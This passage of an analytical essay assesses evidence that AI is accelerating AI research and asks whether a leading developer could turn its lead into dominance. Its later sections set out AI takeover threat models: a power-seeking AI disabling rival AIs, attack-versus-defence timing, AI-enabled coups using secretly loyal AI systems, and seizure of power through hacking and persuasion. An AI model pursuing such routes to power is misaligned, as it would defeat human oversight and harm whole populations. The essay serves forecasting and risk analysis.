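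Other company figures look more dramatic but measure narrower things. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much faster each new model can make training code run. According to Tom's Hardware, the speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. But the test has a clear score, and making one piece of code run 52 times as fast doesn't speed up the whole company as much. No outsider had audited the figures, which Anthropic published days after it filed to go public.

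Staff surveys are even harder to interpret. The Decoder reports that in March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal polls reported an average gain of about twelvefold from the best internal model, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

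In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. The October polls support an alarming conclusion instead but, like that survey, they depend on people guessing how they would have worked without AI.

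Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would be leading its research by mid-2027. The six-month rise is good evidence that automation is spreading quickly. However, Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Claude may have first taken over the work that was easiest to hand over.

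In September OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is to build a system by March 2028 that can advance AI research itself.

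### Anthropic's own threshold

Companies can also choose which of their estimates to make public. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because scores on its most concrete tests had begun to reach the maximum.

The private version of the same report was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, it put the central estimate just below two and said that Anthropic might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR therefore concluded that the public version understated what was happening.

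The factor of two matters because Anthropic has written it into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about when to add safeguards. As Ajeya Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Days before METR's report came out, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

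Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. A separate METR paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The policy requires the pace to double from its fastest earlier rate, but METR compared it with an average that may have been unusually slow. The filing is therefore better evidence that Anthropic takes the acceleration seriously than that the pace has exactly doubled. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, but Anthropic commits itself to very little by saying "may imminently".

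### Controlled tests

A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems, because it compares work done with AI to similar work done without it. METR ran one between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers worked on real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took about 20% longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

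The slowdown no longer applies, because today's tools are far better than those of early 2025. But skilled people misjudged even the direction of the effect, so their estimates of fourfold or twelvefold gains still deserve caution. The estimated gains are much larger than the error in the trial, though, so it would be a stretch to conclude that staff at Anthropic gain nothing.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) no longer trust its data, as they explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to understate AI's effect. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. They also couldn't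 reliably measure how long a task took when someone ran several AI agents at once.

No reliable randomised estimate exists for current tools, and one is becoming harder to get because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful. A company could still randomly assign whole teams or projects to work without AI, but this would slow some of its own research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

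Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. Still, both cases fit what METR heard at Anthropic. AI can do much of the work of building and running experiments, while people still decide which ideas are worth trying and whether the answer is good.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that a doubled pace of AI progress, even if these AIs are only assistants, implies that researchers are working much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one input to that progress. She wants to know how much faster they must be working.

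Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up from AI as one where a company would be equally happy to have no AI but technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. This is worth more than hiring four times as many people, who would get in one another's way.

Cotra's inference has three steps:

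1. AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose each supplied half of past progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For the total pace to double, software must improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If software supplied two-thirds of past progress, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
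2. Software progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight, in a formula where progress rises with the square root of each. If the computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. Hiring hasn't kept up with this need, and AI must make up the difference. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10.

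She stresses that the result is very uncertain and notes that it is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. The polls are weak evidence, so this agreement adds little support for her result.

The first two steps are very sensitive to their inputs. The table leaves out the third step and assumes that half of past progress came from software and that AI caused all of the acceleration. Its last column gives labour a weight of one-third, the figure Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's spending.

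| Overall pace, compared with the past | Software pace | Labour speed-up, weight of one-half | Labour speed-up, weight of one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

METR would not have been surprised by any pace in this table, yet the implied labour speed-up ranges from under 3 to 125. The higher figures are hard to believe. If researchers were working 27 times as fast, it would probably be obvious to everyone at the company, and even the emoji polls averaged only 12.

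Someone who doubts that Anthropic's researchers are working ten times as fast therefore has reason to doubt that AI alone has doubled the pace. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was giving Anthropic even a fourfold speed-up at the time of Mythos Preview. Anyone who still thinks so must believe either that the newer models brought a very large gain or that one of Cotra's assumptions is wrong.

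One candidate is the assumption about computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its public findings don't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as it would have had on the old trend, tripling the pace of software progress would require labour to be 4.5 times as productive, instead of 9 times. Faster hiring would lower that figure further.

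Cotra's main point holds despite these doubts. If AI caused most of the acceleration, it must be speeding up researchers by more than it speeds up overall progress. What happens next depends heavily on whether the factor is closer to three or ten, and we can't determine which from the published evidence.

### Flat results, human direction and more chips

Some readers of the public evidence saw no intelligence explosion. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read AI systems' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. His essay came out before METR's assessment, which included data on unreleased models. Even thezvi, who thinks the acceleration has been obvious for some time, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for one jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace.

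METR's data weaken Naam's case against an acceleration, but they don't remove his reason for doubt. An AI could improve twice as fast on tasks that have clear answers and still make little progress on the open-ended work of research. The benchmark index would then overstate how much each new model helps to build the next one.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that this is a new kind of phenomenon. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he uses "weak recursion" to describe a technology being an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron tools helped people make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion would require a technology to plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI, but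 almost none of strong recursion. He notes that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and that people probably did most of the specifying.

The distinction is useful for judging how far automation has gone and whether people remain in control, but less useful for predicting speed. Progress at a company whose managers choose every goal could still accelerate without limit if each new model made the staff productive enough, and an AI that designed its successor alone might do so slowly. Ball himself expects that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year than anyone has yet seen.

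Ball's point about computing power is more damaging to the idea of an explosion. AI companies need chips to run agents that write code and analyse experiments, as well as for training. Ball points out that every leading company has greatly expanded its computing power for running these agents since METR's baseline period. Other sceptics argued that capital spending on compute has grown even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

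This doesn't contradict METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, because the amount of AI labour depends partly on how many chips a company devotes to running AI. A company can get more AI labour by running more AIs or by making each one more capable. If Anthropic's AIs do ten times as much work because the company runs ten times as many, the gain will stop growing when it can't buy more chips, whereas if each AI is far more capable, better models will bring still more labour. METR's public findings don't show how much of the acceleration came from each source.

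### Why faster is not yet self-sustaining

Suppose a company used to make 10 points of progress a year and AI raises this to 20. Progress might stay at 20 points a year, because each improvement in the AI only offsets the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Or it might rise to 30 the next year and 45 the year after. The first year looks the same in both cases, and METR had about one year of data after the change.

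Anthropic's estimates rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in one technical report to 1.7 in another, and METR later estimated 1.9. A pace that was still increasing would produce this rise, but so could adding a few strong models, because each figure estimates the average pace over a period and METR's interval easily includes the two earlier figures.

To be self-sustaining, acceleration must also continue without growth in outside inputs, and nobody has observed AI research under that condition. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, though no faster than before. In Cotra's example, where compute supplied half of past progress, freezing the hardware would immediately cut the pace from 2 times the old rate to 1.5 times. Researchers would also get no additional chips for experiments, so the pace would fall further unless the AIs improved quickly enough to compensate.

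If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, the loop would be closer to the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, a 15% rise in research productivity for each index point. On their data, a tenfold gain over 16 points would just about meet it. But the newer models have presumably added more points, which lowers the gain per point.

Cotra thinks it is a reasonable default that better AI will keep speeding up researchers more and more, and says that a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. METR's eleven weeks of access give this some support, because they could have revealed an obvious bottleneck, such as a shortage of data, and did not. But the feedback loop can still weaken if each new idea takes more work than the last, and most of the evidence on whether this is happening is in the part that Anthropic removed.

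A better test would be to measure the pace of research over several generations of models and subtract the contribution of extra chips and staff. If the adjusted pace kept rising, the case for self-sustaining acceleration would be much stronger. If it settled at about twice the old rate, AI would have brought a large but limited gain.

### Automation, acceleration and concentration

This evidence supports automation more than the other two parts of the prediction. AI does a large share of the engineering at two leading companies, and its share is growing fast. The evidence is weaker for automating judgement and the choice of problems, where people still do the most important work.

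A doubled pace of AI research is more likely if the research is about to sustain its own acceleration than if AI will remain a useful assistant with limited effects. It is hardly five times as likely, though, since good assistants could also double the pace. Raising a person's credence from 80% to 95% would take evidence about that strong, so a doubled pace should raise it by less, even if acceleration were the only part of the claim in doubt.

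The measurements provide very little evidence about concentration. METR studied one company, and a speedup at Anthropic doesn't show whether its rivals are falling behind unless someone measures them in the same way. OpenAI reports that its own research is becoming more automated too. Anthropic removed the evidence because it could help other developers go faster, which implies that they could use the same methods if they learned of them.

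## How far ahead the leading developer is

The leading AI developers score close together on public tests. The most useful record of who has led is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days.

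### Models and developers

Companies have led for longer than seven weeks, because a new leading model often replaces an older one from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini and then its o1 kept the company in first place for 194 days from September 2024. By the same scores, OpenAI led again for 161 days in 2025, from the release of o3-pro in June until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. No developer has since matched OpenAI's first lead, which lasted nearly a year.

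The median also depends on how often companies release models. If one company had no serious rival and released a slightly better model every seven weeks, the median would still be seven weeks.

Some changes of lead are too small to mean much. In the June data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with a margin of error on each that spanned more than ten points. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and it revises old scores when it adds new tests. In its May scores, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks in February and March 2026. In the later scores it never led, and OpenAI was ahead from December 2025 to June 2026.

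### The race in late 2026

In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. The top score had risen by about one and a half points a month since GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, so Google's three-point gap put it about two months behind.

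Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174, five points above the previous record and higher than the recent trend predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Ten days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it, according to *AI #195*, a newsletter by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI could hardly have copied Fable 5.2 in ten days, so it must already have had its own model well under way.

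Results were similar on a second index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Google announced in October that Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, and Fable 5.2 overtook it in November, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. Within about a month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each held or shared first place on at least one of the two indexes.

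An average can hide a large lead on a particular task. Mantell and Stewart described a test in which GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its games of the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* at the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17%, and the other models tested won almost none. A general index might not reveal a similar gap in the ability to do AI research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

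### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. The gap between the best open-weight models and the frontier is therefore a rough measure of how far behind the rest of the world is.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it measured the time since the leading model was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag rises to six months if it is measured from the last date on which the open-weight model would have had the higher score outright. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the lag has grown slightly.

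Estimates of how far a single open model lags behind closed models can differ by a factor of two, depending on the index used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. On the ECI, the first closed model to outscore GLM-5.2 was Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months before it.

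| Follower | Test | Period or date | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | ECI, allowing for the margin of error | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models | ECI, with a higher score outright | January to May 2026 | 6 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | ECI, with a higher score outright | June 2026 | About 7 months |
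| Open-weight models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models | ECI | From 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The furniture and cybersecurity results come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On the cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, while the best closed models scored 171. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues described a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

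Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. And developers of closed models don't always release their best models. A trial of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work also suggests a larger gap in practice. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and open-weight models struggled even with those.

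Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag partly measure the same thing. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and the leaders of late 2026 were American too. If the actors are countries instead of companies, a single actor has therefore led for more than three years.

None of these lags measures the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, which is usually another closed American company. OpenAI and Anthropic were level on October's ECI scores.

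### Who has the chips

Computing power is less evenly spread than test scores. About 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, according to November figures from Bogaart and colleagues based on chip import data. These figures show where the chips are but not who controls them, since a company can rent chips in another country, and a data centre in Texas may belong to one company and run another's models.

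The American share is also divided among rivals. If five companies split it equally, each would have about 14% of the world's compute. That would be more than all of China has by the same count, but far from a majority.

These shares can change quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity has grown at the same rate, 60% of today's stock is less than a year old. At that pace, a company that started with no chips and bought half of next year's supply would own about 30% of the world's stock by the end of the year. Compute can therefore protect a developer's lead only while that developer keeps buying chips, and a rich latecomer could catch up in hardware.

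Leading companies also depend on one another for chips. Zvi noted in *AI #192* that Anthropic had raised $63 billion in debt for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Google could in principle refuse to supply more TPUs if Anthropic began to build a large lead, though it would lose a very large customer.

Hardware also gets past national restrictions. American export controls are meant to limit China's access to advanced chips, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips there through Malaysia. The leading companies spend far more than that.

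### How a lead leaks

Developers used to learn about one another's methods mainly from published research. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The leading companies now publish much less about how they train their best models, but many Chinese developers still release their models and descriptions of their methods.

Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from several rivals after its Llama 4 models disappointed. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, whose ECI score was close to the record from four months earlier. Meta also had enormous amounts of money and computing power, so we can't tell how much of its recovery came from the new staff.

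A developer can copy a skill from a stronger model without knowing how that model was built. In a method called distillation, it asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can cost much less than developing the skill did. Companies forbid rivals to do this, but enforcement is hard. Zvi reported in October 2026 that people had committed fraud to distil OpenAI's models on a massive scale through its API, which gives programmers paid access to them. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw involved. Rivals can't distil a model that a company keeps to itself, because they can't query it.

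Rivals can also steal unreleased models. A trained model is a set of files, and someone who copied them could run it without repeating the research. Thieves could also steal ideas. Zvi described how security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through weaknesses in other companies' software. They were looking for flaws to fix, but a spy could have used the same route. Stolen files would let a rival catch up once, but to stay level it would still need chips, skilled staff and perhaps another theft.

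Rivals may also make the same discovery independently. In September 2024, OpenAI showed with o1-preview that a model could solve harder problems by reasoning at length before answering, but it hid the model's full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1, the first very capable open-weight reasoning model, four months later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Just knowing that a method works can save a rival a lot of time, because it doesn't have to find out whether the method is worth the money.

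### Secrecy and restricted access

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November report because it might help rivals go faster. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish added that speeding rivals up would worsen the risks METR was worried about. A company that considers rapid AI progress dangerous therefore has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to guard its methods.

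This suggests that Anthropic believes it knows useful things that at least some rivals don't. It is only weak evidence that Anthropic leads overall, since a company slightly behind would also guard its best ideas. OpenAI and Google presumably have secrets of their own.

Companies can also limit who uses a finished model. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, only to approved customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) recounts that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before the model's public release. Such limits exist mainly to prevent misuse, but they also make distillation harder and leave outsiders with less evidence of what the model can do.

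### What public scores miss

METR's report is unusual in showing how much is missing from the public record. According to The Indian Express, METR identified an unreleased model from 2022, in addition to the three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, so leaving models unreleased is not a new practice.

A public ranking can show the wrong leader if companies wait for different lengths of time before releasing their models. Suppose company A finishes a model that scores 174 in July and releases it in November, and company B finishes one that scores 172 in October and releases it at once. During October the public ranking puts B first, though A has been ahead since July. If both companies had waited four months, the ranking would be out of date but in the right order. At the recent rate of progress, a three-month difference in waiting time amounts to about four and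 a half ECI points, which is more than separated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in October.

Even the longest lead on record, the 352 days between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, is uncertain because it is measured by public releases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so its real lead began before the release. But rivals had unreleased models too, and one of them may have caught up before Claude 3 Opus came out.

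Outsiders also get less out of a released model than its developer does. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power ordinary users have. The figure is loose, but two companies with equally good models could still do very different amounts of research if one has much more computing power.

Better measurements are possible. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that has not yet had further training for particular uses. If every leading company tested its unreleased models on the same hidden text, an auditor could compare the models without learning how the companies built them. The test would miss abilities that come from later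 training.

### From a close race now to a close race later

Public data show that no developer has led for as long as a year since GPT-4, but that pattern may not continue. In January 2024, OpenAI had led the ECI for ten months, and someone extrapolating from that might have predicted that one company would keep a long lead, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI within weeks.

Whether the race stays close depends on why it is close now. If followers keep up mainly by distilling released models and hiring people from the leader, a company with automated research could stop most of them from keeping up by keeping its best models private and relying on fewer human researchers who might leave. But if they keep up mainly because they have similar chips and reach similar ideas on their own, automation may not change the gap much, since their own AIs could make the same discoveries.

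The evidence supports both explanations. The four-month gap between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 fits independent discovery, helped by the knowledge that the method worked. The near-tie between OpenAI and Anthropic in November also fits this explanation. But fraudulent distillation and Meta's hiring suggest that companies also expect to gain from one another's work. All this happened while people still directed the research and companies sold access to most of their best models.

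A close race now is only modest evidence against a single winner later, because a runaway lead could easily begin in a close race. Suppose, for illustration, that a close race now is 90% likely if no project will ever pull far ahead and 70% likely if one will. Someone who was 80% confident of a single winner should then drop to about 76%, and someone at 95% should drop to about 94%. But people who expect a single winner can't use the public record to justify near-certainty, because it contains no lead that kept growing until rivals gave up.

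## Whether a lead would become dominance

If AI progress is steady, a lead of a few months gives a developer an edge over its rivals but no power to shut them out. Accelerating progress could change that. Suppose a leader's capability doubles after four months, again after two more, then after one, and then after half a month. Its capability after t months is then 8 ÷ (8 − t) times its starting level. A follower takes the same path four months later.

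| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 6 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 times |
| 7 | 8 | 1.6 | 5 times |
| 7.5 | 16 | 1.78 | 9 times |

The follower is still only four months behind at the end, but those four months now contain more than three doublings.

A ceiling would undo this. If neither side can get past 16, the leader stops there in month 7.5 while the follower keeps improving. The leader's advantage falls to fourfold by month 10 and disappears halfway through month 11. The advantage is at least fourfold for just over three months, and the leader would have to turn it into something permanent in that time.

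Copying would also shrink the gap. If leaks and staff hired from the leader cut the follower's lag to one month, the follower's capability would be 5.3 in month 7.5, and the leader would be only three times as capable. A follower that stole the leader's month-7 model would be half as capable as the leader two weeks later.

The follower might not need to steal anything. If the leader sells access to its newest AI, and the follower uses that AI for its own research from month 4 onwards, both may improve at the same percentage rate, which would keep the leader's advantage at 2 times. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best AI to itself, but it would lose revenue that could pay for its chips.

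### Bostrom and Kokotajlo on decisive leads

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the best-known account of how a lead could end the competition. He argued that the outcome depends largely on how long AI takes to get from the human level to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to be making the transition at the same time, but if it takes decades, several probably will be. He thought either result was possible for anything in between.

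*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, quotes one of Bostrom's examples. A project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and it starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. It takes nine months to reach the "crossover point", after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more months to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore has a superintelligence in month 12, while the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

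The dates follow from the assumptions, but the conclusion also requires that three months with a vastly superior AI be long enough to overcome everyone who lacks one. Bostrom recognised that whoever has such an advantage may not use it. The United States, for example, didn't use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world. But he thought an AI with open-ended goals would have fewer reasons for restraint than a government does.

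The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that a slow takeoff could still produce a single winner, although many people had taken all this to mean that it wouldn't. His reason was that a lead of fixed length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress, and at sixty times it is worth thirty. Aircraft improved gradually between 1915 and 1945, but the air force of 1945 would easily have defeated the air force of 1915.

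Kokotajlo's argument works only if the lag doesn't shrink as progress speeds up, and Hanson supposed that it would shrink. Some causes of delay, such as building a data centre or placing a spy, take a fixed time. But rediscovering the leader's ideas takes less time once the follower's AIs speed up its research. Suppose a six-month lag consists of two months of waiting for hardware and four of research. If the follower's research becomes ten times as fast, the lag falls to 2.4 months. At ten times the normal pace, that equals two years of ordinary progress, compared with five years if the lag had stayed at six months.

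### Attack, defence and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tried to make the question more exact. They assume that at least one AI with general abilities seeks power, and that the first one to become capable enough will try to disable its rivals for good. A rival survives if it finishes its defences first. A single winner therefore emerges when

attack time < lag + defence time

The time that AIs take to become powerful doesn't appear in this condition, because the model assumes that it is the same for everyone.

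The result of the paper's model depends heavily on the inputs. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack that takes 6 days and a defence that takes 3, a single winner is practically certain. With a lag of 15 days and an attack that takes 30, the probability falls to about 0.3%. Under this model, someone who expects lags of months and attacks that take days should put the probability of a single winner at 92% or more.

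That figure depends almost entirely on the guess that an attack takes days. An AI might plausibly disable another AI on a company's servers that quickly, but disarming a large country would surely take much longer. If an attack takes a year and a defence takes two months, the leader needs to be more than ten months ahead. The best American developers have recently been within a few weeks or months of one another.

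The model also treats a finished defence as perfect, however much stronger the attacker has become. As a result, the speed and shape of takeoff do not affect its results, contrary to Bostrom's example. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that both would matter if the stronger side were more likely to win. That assumption seems more realistic, since defences that hold against an AI twice as capable might well fail against one nine times as capable.

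An AI would also have to want to attack. Suppose it values total victory at 100, peaceful coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If it would lose little by failing, so that a failed attack is worth 50, it should attack at any chance above 20%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failure worse for the attacker, for example through sanctions by the other AIs.

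More rivals make it harder for one attacker to defeat them all. An attacker with a 90% chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 59% chance of beating all five, if the outcomes are independent. It must also divide its resources among them. And an AI that isn't sure it is in the lead has more reason to defend itself, because a rival may be about to attack. This uncertainty is likely because developers often keep their best models unreleased.

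Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that both sides would prefer a bargain to a fight, because the leader can't credibly promise not to attack later, when it will be even stronger. But they concede that large gains from trade might persuade the leader to keep that promise.

### Winning without an attack

Davidson asked in a 2025 essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, whether a country could come to dominate just by growing. Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth rates rise over time, the larger one may pull away.

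Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another, and each economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold. The larger economy's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 86% without any attack or cheating.

This works only if each economy's growth depends on its own size alone. If the two trade freely and share technology, growth may depend on their combined size, so both grow at the same rate and the leader's share stays at 60%. To pull ahead, the leader would have to keep its technology at home and do without the foreign parts and materials it now buys. A country that outgrew the others might also contain several competing AI companies, so there would be a single winner only if we count countries rather than companies.

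A project could also take over the state it operates in. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and his colleagues Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI removes an old safeguard, because people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who might refuse. AI systems that replace those people could be loyal to one leader, openly or in secret. A small group might also have exclusive access to AIs that are superb at strategy and hacking.

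Chan and colleagues share the worry that automating the work of the state could reduce the human support needed to seize power. They add that people with secret access to a frontier system might use it to persuade key decision-makers.

A coup requires a much smaller lead than world domination, because the plotters only have to get ahead of their own government. Foreign rivals might be only days behind and still unable to prevent it. A coup also doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since merely good AI might be enough to replace unwilling officials. But a successful coup gives its leaders control of only one country, and foreign powers may still have comparable AI and nuclear weapons. So the danger of a coup is much better evidence that power could become concentrated within a country than that one project would dominate the world.

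### Factories, defences, warheads and allies

A developer with a lead in software has to turn it into a lead in something else, such as weapons, before it can overpower a state. Slow experiments are one obstacle, and Chan and colleagues add that even AIs far more capable than people may have to wait for specialised materials and regulatory approval. Suppose the leading developer designs an unbeatable drone but needs a year to build the factory. A rival four months behind could have a similar design long before the factory produces its first drone.

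A leader in a hurry would therefore rely on things that already exist, perhaps by breaking into other people's computers or persuading people to do what it wants. Hacking is probably the fastest route, but defenders can use AI too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain why the amount of effort matters. If a program has a hundred flaws and attacker and defender each find one, they have almost certainly found different ones, so the attacker can still get in. A defender with enough AI labour to find and fix all hundred would leave nothing to exploit. More AI on both sides could therefore favour the defence, but a ninefold advantage might let a leader find flaws that its rivals can't.

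An open attack on a nuclear-armed rival would have to meet a very high standard. If the rival had 300 deliverable warheads and the attack disabled 99% of them, the remaining three could still destroy three cities. The leader also couldn't rehearse the attack on the real weapons, so it would have to trust its AI's predictions.

Nuclear deterrence is less useful against slower threats. No government is likely to start a nuclear war because its share of world output has fallen from 15% to 14%, though many such losses could leave it powerless. Deterrence also protects only states, because rival companies have no nuclear weapons.

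Trade gives a leader another reason to leave its rivals alone, as in J. Storrs Hall's picture of AIs that specialise. But this protection fails if the leader would gain more from conquest than from trade. If a leader's AIs could produce nearly everything cheaply, a follower's exports might be worth little to the leader.

Followers could instead join forces. In the worked example, two followers that pooled their capabilities in month 4 would equal the leader. By month 7.5, a coalition would need nine members to do so, even if capabilities simply add up. A coalition is therefore most useful early, when its members have the least evidence that they need one.

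Governments may be too slow to stop a lead from becoming dominance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century running at ten times its real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Faster technological progress doesn't make people deliberate faster. AI advisers might help, but the leader would have better ones than the followers.

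### Merging projects and sabotaging them
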